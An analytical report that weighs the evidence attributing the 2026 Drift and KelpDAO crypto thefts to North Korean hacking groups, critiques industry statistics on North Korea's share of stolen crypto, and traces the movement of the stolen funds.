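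Barnhart told The Record that North Korea has long used outsiders for such work. He cited the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in which two women put a nerve agent on the victim's face, thinking they were taking part in a prank show. But he said he had never seen North Korea use intermediaries to this extent, and TRM Labs wrote that the meetings may be unprecedented in North Korea's crypto thefts.

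The meetings were too unusual to count as a match with North Korea's past thefts. They do show that the attackers had money, patience and enough organization to run people in several countries, which makes a lone hacker very unlikely. A state's hackers have those resources, but a rich criminal gang might too. The intermediaries could help identify the culprit more directly than any pattern of payments, because even those who were deceived may know who recruited them, paid them and told them what to say.

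### What Mandiant found

Drift hired Mandiant to examine the affected devices. On April 5, Drift said Mandiant had not yet attributed the theft because it had to finish that examination first. In its later recovery plan, Drift said Mandiant had confirmed that the attacker was affiliated with North Korea, but Drift did not name a group. On June 3, Drift reported that Mandiant had "conclusively" attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group.

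Drift gave its grounds in one sentence, which said that the group's general methods matched earlier North Korean operations and also cited "operational telemetry recovered during the review". Telemetry is data that devices and systems record about their own activity, such as which programs ran and which servers they contacted.

Mandiant's finding is the best evidence that North Korea was responsible. The company waited for the devices instead of endorsing the early attributions, and it had information that TRM did not mention having. The money trail to Radiant is the second-best evidence, because SEAL 911 linked the theft to North Korea in a different way. TRM's indicators alone would justify little more than a strong suspicion.

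Outsiders still have to take most of the attribution on trust. Drift published Mandiant's conclusion but not the data behind it, and the word "conclusively" was Drift's. Mandiant knew whom others had blamed before it finished its investigation, so its conclusion may not be fully independent of theirs. Drift also had a reason to prefer blaming North Korea. Gizmodo (2026) reported that some observers blamed Drift's team for "incompetence or worse", and losing customers' money to a foreign state's hackers is easier to excuse than losing it to ordinary thieves. Still, Mandiant's reputation would suffer if it let a client misreport its findings, and nobody has published evidence that an insider stole the money.

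### Which North Korean group?

On April 30, TRM Labs wrote that the attackers belonged to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor and that it was still investigating which one. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reported this correctly.

The new finding fits poorly with TRM's original case. On April 2, TRM had pointed to similarities with the Bybit theft, which investigators attribute to TraderTraitor. If the laundering resembled Bybit's, TraderTraitor should have been the first suspect. Once TRM had ruled that group out, the similarity could support an attribution to North Korea only if several North Korean groups launder money in the same way. They may do so, since they could share methods or hire the same launderers, but TRM did not make that argument on April 30. Instead, it contrasted how TraderTraitor and the Drift thieves had handled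 the stolen money.

TRM's description of the laundering also changed. On April 2 it stressed that the thieves had moved faster than those who robbed Bybit. By April 30 the stolen ether had not moved since the day of the theft, and TRM wrote that the group responsible tends to be measured and cautious. It expected the thieves to take months or years to sell. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the thieves had to hurry only while they held USDC that Circle could freeze. They waited until August to send some of the money through Tornado Cash, according to *Drift Protocol 駭客將 6100 萬美元以太幣轉入 Tornado Cash* (方, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site.

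But TRM described selling stolen crypto quickly as typical of TraderTraitor and waiting a long time as a well-documented North Korean pattern. If both fit North Korea, the timing is little help in deciding whether North Korea did it. The timing is more useful for telling one North Korean group from another, and TRM may have used it that way, since it described the habits of the group responsible and so almost certainly had a candidate in mind. Its description is close to CrowdStrike's account of UNC4736 as a group that steals smaller sums at a steadier pace, although the Drift theft was more than five times as large as the one from Radiant.

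Several publications misreported TRM's conclusion. ForkLog (2026) reported that TRM, Elliptic and the security company Diverg had all identified TraderTraitor as the Drift attacker. It relied on an April 3 post in which Diverg said it could confirm this "along with TRM Labs and Elliptic". At that point TRM had not named a group and had only compared the theft with the one at Bybit, which may have caused the mistake. Even after TRM's correction, *North Korea's Crypto Hack Surge Put Drift and Kelp DAO in Focus* (Islam, 2026) attributed both April thefts to TraderTraitor and again cited TRM and Elliptic for Drift.

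In its status update of April 9, Nexus Mutual wrongly said that TRM and Elliptic had independently named UNC4736. Drift had named the group, based on SEAL 911's work, and TRM still considered the question open three weeks later. In October, 方 also reported that TRM and Chainalysis pointed to UNC4736, but cited no statement by either company. TRM's half-year report of July 1 counted the theft as North Korean, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026).

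The two names that actually conflict are UNC4736, which Drift gave in April, and UNC6862, which Mandiant had given by June. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized". Mandiant gives a number to each new cluster of activity it finds, and merges two clusters if it later concludes that the same people were behind both. The new number may therefore mean only that Mandiant lacked the evidence to merge the Drift attackers with the Radiant attackers. The two could also be separate groups that share money or staff, which would fit Drift's statement that UNC6862 has "direct ties" to state hackers involved in similar attacks. In either case, North Korea would still be responsible. SEAL 911 may also have been wrong about the money trail, in which case the attribution to North Korea would depend much more on Mandiant's work.

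How North Korea organizes its hackers makes this harder to settle. Sekoia's *Beyond Lazarus*, a September 2026 study written with Kudelski Security, divides what analysts used to call Lazarus into six clusters and describes constant reorganization of the units behind such clusters, so the same people could appear under a new label after a reshuffle. According to The Hacker News, DomainTools, which researches internet infrastructure, found that North Korea deliberately keeps the tools for its different missions separate. That can make one organization look like several. Drift has not said whether Mandiant tested the link to Radiant, or whether it still believes that UNC4736 was involved.

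## Why does TRM Labs attribute the KelpDAO theft to North Korea, and who agrees?

On April 30, TRM Labs attributed the KelpDAO theft to North Korea and named TraderTraitor as the group responsible. It cited where the attackers got their starting money and how they laundered what they stole. The funding evidence is more specific than anything TRM offered for Drift because it leads to a named person and an earlier theft. Investigators who examined LayerZero's systems also blamed North Korea with high confidence, but were less sure that the group was TraderTraitor.

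### The money that paid for the attack

TRM traced part of the pre-funding as far back as 2018, to a Bitcoin wallet belonging to Wu Huihui, a Chinese cryptocurrency broker. It says other funds came "more directly" from a theft at BtcTurk, a Turkish exchange, which it also attributes to TraderTraitor. TRM did not publish the addresses, transactions or amounts, so outsiders cannot repeat the tracing or tell how much of the money came from each source.

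Wu is an over-the-counter trader, a broker who deals directly with customers. In April 2023, US prosecutors charged Wu with helping to launder cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen from exchanges. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Representative Charged in Crypto Laundering Conspiracies* describes the alleged scheme. Sim Hyon Sop, who represented a North Korean state bank, wanted to spend stolen cryptocurrency on goods for the government, but the sellers expected US dollars. Sim sent instructions to a middleman known as Jammy Chen, who recruited Wu and another trader, Cheng Hung Man, to find front companies that would make the payments.

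The US Treasury sanctioned Wu, Cheng and Sim at about the same time. According to its *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*, the goods included tobacco and communications devices, and Wu converted millions of dollars in cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers in 2021. The Justice Department noted that an indictment is only an allegation.

TRM may have unusually good grounds for saying that the wallet was Wu's. The Justice Department thanked Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who is now an investigator at TRM, for significant assistance with the cases. TRM's label could therefore come from evidence that prosecutors collected rather than from guesswork about which addresses have the same owner. Carlsen's involvement also means that TRM and the US government may not be independent sources on Wu.

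Even if the label is right, the bitcoin could have changed hands in the eight or so years between its time in Wu's wallet and the KelpDAO attack. Wu also had other customers. In a separate indictment, prosecutors accused Wu of making more than 1,500 trades for US customers without a license. Any of those customers could have bought the bitcoin and sold it on.

TRM traced money leaving Wu's wallet, which is weaker evidence of North Korean involvement than money arriving there from a theft would be. In the scheme that prosecutors described, hackers sent stolen coins to brokers, who paid North Korea's suppliers in dollars. A broker who takes in stolen coins will usually sell them to somebody else. North Korean hackers may have bought bitcoin from Wu or received payments from the wallet, but TRM did not explain the connection.

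The date is another weakness. The Treasury wrote that North Korea had been stealing cryptocurrency since at least late 2017, so Wu could have worked for its hackers by 2018. But the only transactions the Treasury dated were from 2021, and the Justice Department's announcement gives no dates for Wu's part in the scheme.

The link to Wu is still some evidence of North Korean involvement, because few thieves would have starting money that traces back to a broker whom the United States had accused of laundering for North Korea. But the Treasury described Wu's clients only as hackers working with Lazarus Group, a label it used broadly, so the link does little to identify which North Korean group was responsible.

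The money from BtcTurk is better evidence. TRM called this trail more direct, and stolen money used to prepare another theft has probably stayed with the original thieves. They might have sold it to other criminals, but they had much less time to do so than in the eight years since 2018.

Thieves have robbed BtcTurk twice, and TRM did not specify which theft it meant. According to Halborn, a blockchain security company, they took about $55 million in June 2024 and about $48 million in August 2025. TRM called the theft "recent", which fits the second one better. In both cases the attackers obtained the private keys to the exchange's hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw quickly.

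This trail shows at most that the same people robbed BtcTurk and KelpDAO. It implicates North Korea only if North Korea robbed BtcTurk. After the 2025 BtcTurk theft, crypto.news (2025) reported that the security company PeckShield had noticed laundering patterns consistent with Lazarus Group, which weakly supports TRM's view.

The uncertainty in the two steps compounds. To use invented numbers, if there were a 90% chance that the BtcTurk thieves also robbed KelpDAO, and an 80% chance that TraderTraitor robbed BtcTurk, the chance of both would be 72%. This calculation leaves out all the other evidence. It shows only that the trail cannot make TraderTraitor's guilt in the KelpDAO case much more certain than its guilt in the BtcTurk case.

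### The resemblance to the Bybit laundering

TRM's second reason is that the laundering followed TraderTraitor's usual pattern. The thieves exchanged about $175 million in ether for bitcoin, mostly through THORChain, a service that swaps currencies between blockchains without checking users' identities. The Bybit thieves had converted most of the stolen money the same way in early 2025. TRM also considered the use of Chinese intermediaries typical of TraderTraitor.

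Bybit is a better comparison than BtcTurk because a government has named the culprit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the hack to TraderTraitor and said the thieves were quickly converting the stolen money to bitcoin and other assets spread across thousands of addresses.

But any well-informed thief in this position would probably have chosen THORChain. TRM described it as almost alone among large services of its kind in refusing to consider freezing stolen money. On April 21, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, had seized 30,766 ether that the KelpDAO thieves left there, which gave them a fresh reason to worry that the rest would be frozen.

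The resemblance would be stronger evidence if the same intermediaries had handled the money from both thefts, but TRM did not say whether they had.

TRM found it almost inexplicable that the thieves left so much money where someone could freeze it. Carlsen has since argued that North Korean hackers are sloppy compared with other state hackers, according to HeadTopics' *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태*, a Korean summary of an interview he gave in November. He said they don't expect to be punished, so they focus on selling quickly instead of hiding their tracks.

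Other researchers who blamed TraderTraitor found the attackers' on-chain execution highly deliberate and thought this matched the group's earlier thefts. This does not contradict the observation that the laundering was careless, because a group can steal carefully and launder the money carelessly. But if both care and carelessness count as signs of TraderTraitor, neither helps much to distinguish it from other thieves.

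### What LayerZero's investigators found

The theft went through LayerZero's systems, so LayerZero had evidence that wasn't on the blockchain. It hired Mandiant and CrowdStrike to investigate the break-in. It also hired zeroShadow, which helped track and seize the stolen tokens.

LayerZero wrote in its May 18 report that Mandiant and CrowdStrike both attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence, based on their forensic investigation. They had medium confidence that the attacker was associated with UNC4899, Mandiant's name for TraderTraitor. Their lower confidence about the group is reasonable, since North Korean groups share tools.

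The opening summary leaves out these confidence levels and says that Mandiant, CrowdStrike and independent researchers all attribute the attack to TraderTraitor. LayerZero also published the summary as a separate announcement, and anyone who read only the announcement would think the investigators were as sure of the group as of the country.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike had considerable evidence to examine. The deceived developer's computer held two malicious programs. The attackers later deleted some of their files, but crashes on the altered nodes had saved copies of the computers' memory, from which Mandiant recovered two more malicious programs. It did not recover a third, which controlled when the data was falsified.

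LayerZero did not explain which of these findings pointed to North Korea. It described the programs in detail but did not report that any North Korean group had used them before. The attackers' internet addresses probably helped little, because the attackers connected through ordinary commercial services that hide a user's location. The name of the code repository that infected the developer's computer suggests the attackers disguised it as a test for job candidates. The Contagious Interview campaign used that trick, but other hackers can copy it.

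The investigators may have kept better evidence private, as security companies often do to avoid teaching attackers how to escape detection. LayerZero did publish digital fingerprints of the malicious files, which other companies can compare with those from earlier attacks, so its attribution is easier to check than Drift's.

LayerZero also cited two independent researchers, known online as tanuki42 and tayvano. They traced the attacking wallet's initial funding back through a mixer to addresses previously linked to payments for TraderTraitor's infrastructure, which normally means servers and internet domains. Such a payment is a closer link to the hackers than a payment from a broker such as Wu, because the hackers or their helpers have to buy infrastructure before an attack. If the trail is right, it is also good evidence that TraderTraitor in particular was responsible.

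The trail is only as reliable as the demixing. LayerZero did not say which mixer the money went through, how much money there was, how the researchers made the match, or who first linked the addresses to TraderTraitor. Those details would show whether the demixing was close to certain or only a plausible guess.

It is also unclear how this trail relates to the ones TRM described. TRM did not mention a mixer. The researchers may have followed a third source of money, or followed the same money as TRM and stopped at a different point. Separate trails would make each other more credible, but if they all pass through the same withdrawal from a mixer, one wrong match would invalidate all of them.

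The researchers added that the attackers behaved differently on the blockchain from other North Korean groups. Such differences are more useful for identifying the group than a general resemblance to North Korean thefts, but LayerZero did not describe them.

Protos' *CHART* reports that Taylor Monahan (Tayvano) challenged some of the cases in an international report on North Korean crypto thefts. Monahan's agreement that North Korea was behind the KelpDAO theft is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from someone who blames North Korea for most large thefts.

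ZeroShadow supported the attribution as well, but LayerZero gave neither its reasons nor its level of confidence.

LayerZero paid Mandiant, CrowdStrike and zeroShadow, and like Drift, it had a reason to prefer blaming state hackers, especially during its dispute with KelpDAO. Mandiant and CrowdStrike also examined the same break-in for the same client, and TRM had already publicly named TraderTraitor before LayerZero published their findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. But the two firms are competitors with reputations to protect, and a client that wanted the most convincing story is unlikely to have asked for only "medium confidence" in identifying the group.

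Mandiant also investigated the Drift theft and attributed it to UNC6862, a different label from the one it used for the KelpDAO theft. Mandiant had access to evidence from both victims, so its use of two labels somewhat supports TRM's view that two different groups were responsible. This is not proof, because Mandiant could still merge the labels.

Other companies have since attributed the KelpDAO theft to North Korea. In May, Arkham (2026), a blockchain data company, attributed both April thefts to Lazarus Group. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, from the security company CertiK, includes KelpDAO in the $620.9 million that it attributes to North Korea. These reports show that the attribution is widely accepted in the industry, but they add evidence only if the companies did their own tracing.

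North Korea very likely robbed KelpDAO, because the forensic findings and the funding trails are different kinds of evidence and both point to it. TraderTraitor is the most likely group, and no investigator has publicly proposed another, but the case for it depends more on trails whose details remain private.

### Cyvers and Aave

Cyvers, another blockchain security company, was more cautious. It said in April that nobody had confirmed any wallet clustering that tied the theft to the suspected North Korean group. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that Cyvers, which was tracking the stolen money, saw about $175 million move into two new wallets and on towards THORChain and other services.

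Cyvers was reasonably cautious given the evidence at the time, but it did not claim that someone else had robbed KelpDAO. Investigators often need weeks to connect a thief's new wallets to old ones. TRM and LayerZero later described funding trails close to the evidence Cyvers had found lacking, but neither company published enough for Cyvers to check them. It is unclear whether Cyvers has changed its view.

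Aave, a lending service also hit by the theft, raised a stronger objection in a dispute over the ether frozen on Arbitrum. People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea tried to claim the ether. Their lawyers argued that public attributions to Lazarus Group made it North Korean property, The Defiant reported. On May 1, they served a notice that stopped Arbitrum from releasing it.

Aave asked the court on May 4 to lift the restriction. It called the attribution unproven speculation, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026), and "conjecture from posts on the internet", according to DL News. Aave's main argument was that a thief does not own what he steals, which did not depend on who the thief was.

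Both sides had money at stake. The creditors could collect only if the thief was North Korea, while Aave wanted the ether returned to its users. Aave filed its request two weeks before LayerZero published the forensic findings, so it was not responding to the best evidence. But Aave was right that no court had tested the attribution. Later in May, the court allowed Arbitrum's members to vote on sending the ether to Aave, which did not require deciding who had robbed KelpDAO. The ruling left open whether the creditors could eventually claim the ether.

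### What governments have said

The attributions of both April thefts to North Korea come from private companies and independent researchers. The FBI does not appear to have publicly blamed North Korea for the KelpDAO theft, and it is unclear whether it has done so for Drift. It is also unclear whether the US Treasury, South Korea, Japan or the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has publicly blamed North Korea for either theft. Eleven countries set up the team in 2024 to track breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Neither TRM's April report nor LayerZero's May report cites a government attribution of either theft.

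Police had a suspect in the KelpDAO case within three days. When Arbitrum froze the ether, it said its Security Council had acted with input from law enforcement about "the exploiter's identity", according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. The statement named neither the agency nor the suspect, so it doesn't show whether officials already believed North Korea was responsible.

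The lack of an official announcement is weak evidence against the attribution. The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft, but an official attribution can take much longer. Thieves took $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM in May 2024. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* reported that the FBI, the US Defense Department and Japan's National Police Agency did not publicly blame TraderTraitor until that December. By early December 2026, about as much time had passed since the April thefts. Governments may also stay silent to protect an investigation or their sources.

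North Korea has issued a general denial of hacking. On May 3, 15 days after the KelpDAO theft, a spokesperson for its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of inventing a cyber threat for political purposes. *North Korea rejects US cybercrime claims as 'absurd slander'* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the statement but did not describe it as a response to either April theft. Financial News (2026) reported that the ministry was objecting to blame for "recent international hacking incidents", which could include both thefts. The denial is very weak evidence, because North Korea would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible.

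North Korea's more prominent denials came in November and concerned a theft from the exchange Binance, which the FBI blames on North Korea. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, issued statements on two consecutive days denying that the country was responsible. Carlsen rejected those denials in his November interview, and according to HeadTopics he said he would gladly go to court to prove North Korea's responsibility. Neither his offer nor the FBI's attribution extends to Drift or KelpDAO.

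## How much of all crypto theft does TRM Labs put down to North Korea?

TRM Labs attributes most of the money stolen in crypto hacks in 2026 to North Korea. Its published shares for the year range from 61% to 85%, and each depends mainly on who carried out two or three very large thefts. The most widely quoted share is 76%, from the headline of its April report.

### The 76% figure

On April 30, TRM Labs wrote that North Korean hackers had stolen about $577 million since January, or 76% of everything lost to crypto hacks. The thefts from Drift ($285 million) and KelpDAO ($292 million) account for the whole $577 million. TRM did not give the total for all thieves, but it follows from the other two numbers:

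$577 million ÷ 0.76 ≈ $759 million

Everyone else therefore stole about $182 million in four months, less than the thieves took from Drift alone.

The 76% figure depends on TRM being right about both thefts. If North Korea carried out only one of them, its share falls to about 38%, and if it carried out neither, the share falls to zero. Which North Korean group was responsible doesn't affect the figure. North Korea very likely carried out both thefts, so the figure is probably close, but it is not further evidence of North Korea's guilt, because TRM had to decide who the thieves were before it could calculate the share.

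The figure could also be too low, because TRM counts any theft it has not attributed to North Korea as someone else's. If North Korean hackers also took $50 million of the remaining $182 million, their share would be 83%. TRM has raised a year's share before. *North Korean Hackers Stole $600 Million in Crypto in 2023* (TRM Labs, 2024) put North Korea's share for 2023 at almost a third, and added that several hacks in the last days of the year might also turn out to be North Korean. TRM's April 2026 report gives 37% for the same year.

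TRM also wrote that the two thefts made up 3% of the year's incidents through April, which does not fit its later count. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks from January to June, 123 of them in the second quarter, which leaves 84 in the first. Even if April had no other hacks, the two thefts would be 2 out of 86, or 2.3%. If a third of the second quarter's hacks took place in April, the two thefts would be 2 out of about 125, or 1.6%.

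Two thefts round to 3% only if TRM knew of no more than 80 hacks at the end of April. It may have learned of the rest of the 125 later. *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* (Batycka, 2025) reported that TRM had counted 75 incidents for the first half of 2025, and TRM now counts 83. But that is an increase of about a tenth, and going from 80 to 125 would be an increase of more than half. The 3% may instead include a few smaller North Korean thefts, since TRM's summary mentions "a handful of attributed incidents" and four out of 125 would be about 3%. If the 3% is a mistake, it understates how concentrated the losses were.

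### TRM's later figures

TRM updated its count in July and August, and again on October 30 in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, a day after thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance. Chainalysis published its own figure for North Korea's share at almost the same time.

| Company and date | Period in 2026 | North Korea's amount | North Korea's share | What the company counted |
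|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, April 30 | January to April | $577 million | 76% | Hacks; the amount equals Drift plus KelpDAO |
| TRM, July 1 | January to June | $643 million | 66% | 207 hacks and exploits |
| TRM, August 17 | January to June | About $600 million | 61% | 201 hacks |
| TRM, October 30 | January 1 to October 30 | $7.4 billion | 85% | Hacks, including Binance |
| Chainalysis, late October | January 1 to October 29 | Not given | Nearly 89% | Reported losses from "suspected" North Korean attacks |

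In July, TRM wrote that it had earlier put the two April thefts at 71% of losses through April, but it had published 76%. It did not explain the difference. A 71% share implies total losses of about $813 million, $54 million more than a 76% share implies, so TRM had probably learned of more thefts by then.

TRM then said that the share had fallen from 71% to 66% by the end of June. The two figures are not comparable because the 71% covers only Drift and KelpDAO, while the 66% also includes $66 million from other thefts that TRM attributes to North Korea. Drift and KelpDAO alone made up 59% of losses in the first half of the year.

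The August figures are harder to reconcile with July's because they cover the same six months. In August, TRM counted six fewer hacks and attributed about $43 million less to North Korea. Dropping six hacks of median size, about $219,000 each by TRM's July count, would barely change the totals. Dropping six North Korean thefts worth $43 million would not produce the August figures either, because the overall total would also fall, to about $929 million, and North Korea's share would be 65%.

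To get 61%, TRM must have kept the total near $980 million while attributing less of it to North Korea. It may have changed its mind about one or more of the smaller thefts, or the August report may have used an older copy of the data despite being published later. TRM has not said which. Both reports give the same values for Drift and KelpDAO, so neither explanation affects them.

The 85% figure from October depends on the Binance theft, much as the 76% figure depended on the April thefts. It implies that thieves stole about $8.7 billion in total by October 30. If someone other than North Korea robbed Binance, North Korea's share falls to about 12%. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* attributes the theft to TraderTraitor. The FBI does too, whereas neither April attribution appears to have official support.

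### How Chainalysis's figures compare

The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) gives Chainalysis's figure for North Korea's share of crypto theft as nearly 89% for 2026, up from 15% in 2021. A Taiwanese article, 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), notes that the data ended on the day of the Binance theft and that reports of the 89% figure did not say whether it included that theft.

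Chainalysis' total for North Korean crypto theft almost certainly includes the Binance theft. By December 2025, Chainalysis had counted a little over $6.7 billion stolen by North Korea in all years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026) puts Chainalysis' total for 2021 through October 29, 2026 at $13.24 billion. At least $6.5 billion of that must have been added since December 2025, and only the Binance theft is large enough to explain the increase. Chainalysis also attributes that theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026).

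The four-point gap between TRM's 85% and Chainalysis's 89% could come from a modest disagreement about how much other thieves stole. If both companies put North Korea's thefts at $7.4 billion, TRM would be counting about $1.3 billion for other thieves and Chainalysis about $0.9 billion. Neither company has published the list of incidents needed to check this.

The two companies have disagreed far more about earlier years. For 2024, Chainalysis put North Korea's share at 61%, according to CoinGeek, while TRM puts it at 39%. For 2025, Chainalysis's figure is 60% and TRM's is 64%. Part of the 2025 difference may come from what each company counts. Chainalysis included $713 million stolen from individuals' own wallets, and its total of $3.4 billion, reported by Fortune (2025), is about half a billion dollars higher than TRM's. Chainalysis also calculated that North Korea was responsible for 76%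 of the losses from attacks on services in 2025, which matches TRM's headline number only by coincidence.

### What the totals leave out

TRM counts hacks and exploits, which are only one way to steal cryptocurrency. *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* estimates that victims sent about $35 billion to fraud schemes in 2025, roughly 12 times the $2.87 billion that hackers stole. TRM did not say how much of the fraud was North Korean. If none of it was, North Korea's 64% share of hack losses that year would be about 5% of combined losses from hacks and fraud.

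The totals also leave out money that North Korea earns through phishing, social engineering, fraud, scams and the operations of its IT workers, according to TRM's July report. TRM presumably excludes social engineering only where a victim is tricked into sending money directly, since the totals include both April thefts, which began with social engineering. TRM's hack losses for the half-year do, however, include $24 million that robbers took by physically threatening someone.

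Small thefts are the easiest to miss. TRM counts 100 North Korean incidents since 2017, while the independent researcher Taylor Monahan counts 263 between 2016 and early 2026. CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites Monahan's count and notes that mainstream reports leave out hundreds of small thefts from individuals, company founders and minor projects. For 2025, CertiK lists 656 security incidents of all kinds, more than four times TRM's count of nearly 150 hacks, but its total for money lost is only about a fifth higher.

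The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* shows the same pattern in other companies' counts. Quill Audits counted 87 hacks of DeFi services and $935.3 million in losses, which is less than half of TRM's number of incidents but almost as much money. A tracker can therefore miss most small hacks and still get the total losses roughly right, but the number of hacks, and the percentage of them that were North Korean, depend heavily on which incidents it includes. The Block also reported that Immunefi, which runs rewards for finding security flaws, counted $972 million in losses across 207 incidents. These numbers match TRM's exactly, so the two companies probably used the same data and should not count as separate confirmation.

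The totals count everything stolen, including money that was later frozen. By TRM's count, stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum's Security Council froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. TRM's $7.4 billion for 2026 must include that money, because North Korea's other thefts that year were too small to make up the difference. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* puts the frozen amount at $2.8 billion, which would leave the thieves with about $3.6 billion.

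### Why a large share is not a trend

TRM said in its April report that North Korea's share of crypto theft had "accelerated, not plateaued". By its count, the share was below 10% in both 2020 and 2021. It rose to 22% the next year, then to 37% for 2023 and 39% for 2024, before reaching 64% for 2025 and 76% for the first four months of 2026. But a single theft can change a year's figure completely. On March 31, the day before the Drift theft, the same method would have put North Korea's 2026 share at about zero.

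The effect is just as clear in the full years. The $1.46 billion Bybit theft made up about half of the losses in 2025. Without it, North Korea's share would have been about 27%, lower than in 2024. The largest theft of 2022 took $625 million from Ronin, a network built for the video game Axie Infinity, according to Fortune (2023). Without it, North Korea's share for that year drops from 22% to about 7%. Leaving out Binance lowers the 2026 share from 85% to about 44%.

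Without these thefts, North Korea's share still rises, from 7% to 27% to 44%, so TRM may be right that North Korea is becoming more dominant. North Korea's best hackers aim for very large thefts, so a count that ignored them would also be misleading. But three numbers are too few to establish a trend, and Chainalysis's figures show no increase between 2024 and 2025, when TRM's rose by 25 percentage points.

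Figures for part of a year are even less stable. In August 2023, TRM put North Korea's share for the year so far at just over 20%, and by the following January that had grown to almost a third. In 2025 the share fell, by TRM's current numbers, from about 74% of losses in the first half, which included the Bybit hack, to roughly a quarter in the second. The 76% from April 2026 also covers only part of a year, though TRM called it the highest "sustained" share on record.

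North Korea's share can also rise when it steals less. TRM first estimated that North Korean hackers stole $850 million in 2022 and $600 million in 2023, a fall of about 30%. Their share rose because the amount stolen by others fell even more sharply. Dollar amounts avoid this problem, but a single huge theft can still skew them. TRM attributes $12.8 billion in thefts to North Korea since 2017, and $9.1 billion of it came from five thefts: Binance, Bybit, Ronin, DMM and Bitget, an exchange robbed in September 2026.

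A single large theft can also distort an average. Chainalysis reported that the average loss in a suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If North Korea stole $7.4 billion in 2026, as TRM estimates, that average implies about 40 attacks. Excluding the Binance theft, they would average less than $30 million each, well below the 2021 figure.

TRM took the combination of few attacks and large losses as a sign that North Korean hackers were choosing targets more precisely, and this led it to speculate about AI. But its data cover only successful thefts. The two huge losses in April could also have come from hackers making many more attempts, and only a count of failed attempts could distinguish between the two explanations.

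## Where did the stolen money go?

By late October 2026, the Drift thieves had put a little over a third of their ether into Tornado Cash and apparently still held most of the rest. The KelpDAO thieves moved much faster, exchanging about $175 million for bitcoin within two weeks, but Arbitrum's Security Council seized more than $70 million of their ether. Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the seized ether, and as of mid-May a US judge had not decided who owned it.

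### The Drift money

The Drift thieves converted the stolen tokens into USDC and then into ether on Ethereum within hours of the theft. Bitcoinist's *Is Your Crypto Funding Pyonyang?* (2026) reports that Elliptic traced the proceeds to several Ethereum wallets. Circle could no longer freeze the funds once they were in ether, so the main risk of waiting was a fall in ether's price.

The Drift hackers waited almost four months before moving $44 million into the mixer Tornado Cash. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that they did so in under two hours on July 23. ThreatCluster's *Drift Protocol Hack* (2026) gives a more exact amount, 23,095.1 ether worth $44.4 million, but dates the transfer to July 25. Both almost certainly describe the same transfer, since Stone's *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million* (2026) mentions only one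 batch of this size in late July. July 23 is more likely to be right because it comes from L2Beat's count of the mixer's deposits on that day, whereas ThreatCluster's text is a machine-written summary of a news article and may have picked up the date of an alert about the transfer.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides each user's deposit among other people's. It took in about $57 million on July 23, and about 77% of that came from the Drift thieves. If a similar sum had left the mixer soon afterwards, investigators could probably have connected it with the theft. It is unclear where the money went next or whether the thieves have sold any of it.

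ThreatCluster also mentions a transfer of 0.85 ether, then worth about $1,600, to the exchange Bybit, and suggests it was a test. The transfer could be a useful lead because Bybit should have a name for the account's owner, although the name could be false or belong to a stranger.

On October 20, the thieves sent the next large batch to Tornado Cash, an estimated 25,700 ether (about $61 million) from all the connected wallets. CoinTurk's *Drift saldırısında çalınan 32 milyon dolarlık ETH yeniden taşındı* (2026), a report on a Turkish news site, attributes 13,400 ether of this to a single wallet, which sent it in lots of 100.

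Some of the money may also have moved in August. Stone and CoinTurk both say it had not moved for about two months before October 20, but July 23 was almost three months before. The article by 方 on a Taiwanese news site placed some of the mixing in August, and CoinTurk reports that police froze about $9.2 million that month. A smaller movement in August, part of which police caught, would fit these reports, but none of the three articles describes one in any detail.

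CoinTurk says the thieves had between 82,000 and 94,000 ether left. The gap of 12,000 is almost the same as the difference between the two figures for October's transfers, so the higher balance probably leaves out the last of them. Taking the lower balance, the share moved was:

(23,095 + 25,700) ÷ (23,095 + 25,700 + 82,000) ≈ 37%

If 94,000 ether were left, the share would be 34%. The 82,000 ether was worth about $196 million at October's price. Ether had risen by roughly a quarter since the July batch, so what the thieves still held had gained about $38 million in value.

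In April, TRM Labs predicted that the thieves would take months or years to liquidate the money. Their behavior so far fits that prediction, but almost anything except an immediate sale would have. If they keep mixing about 24,000 ether every three months, they will finish around August 2027. However, two batches are too few to establish a schedule, and mixing ether is not the same as selling it.

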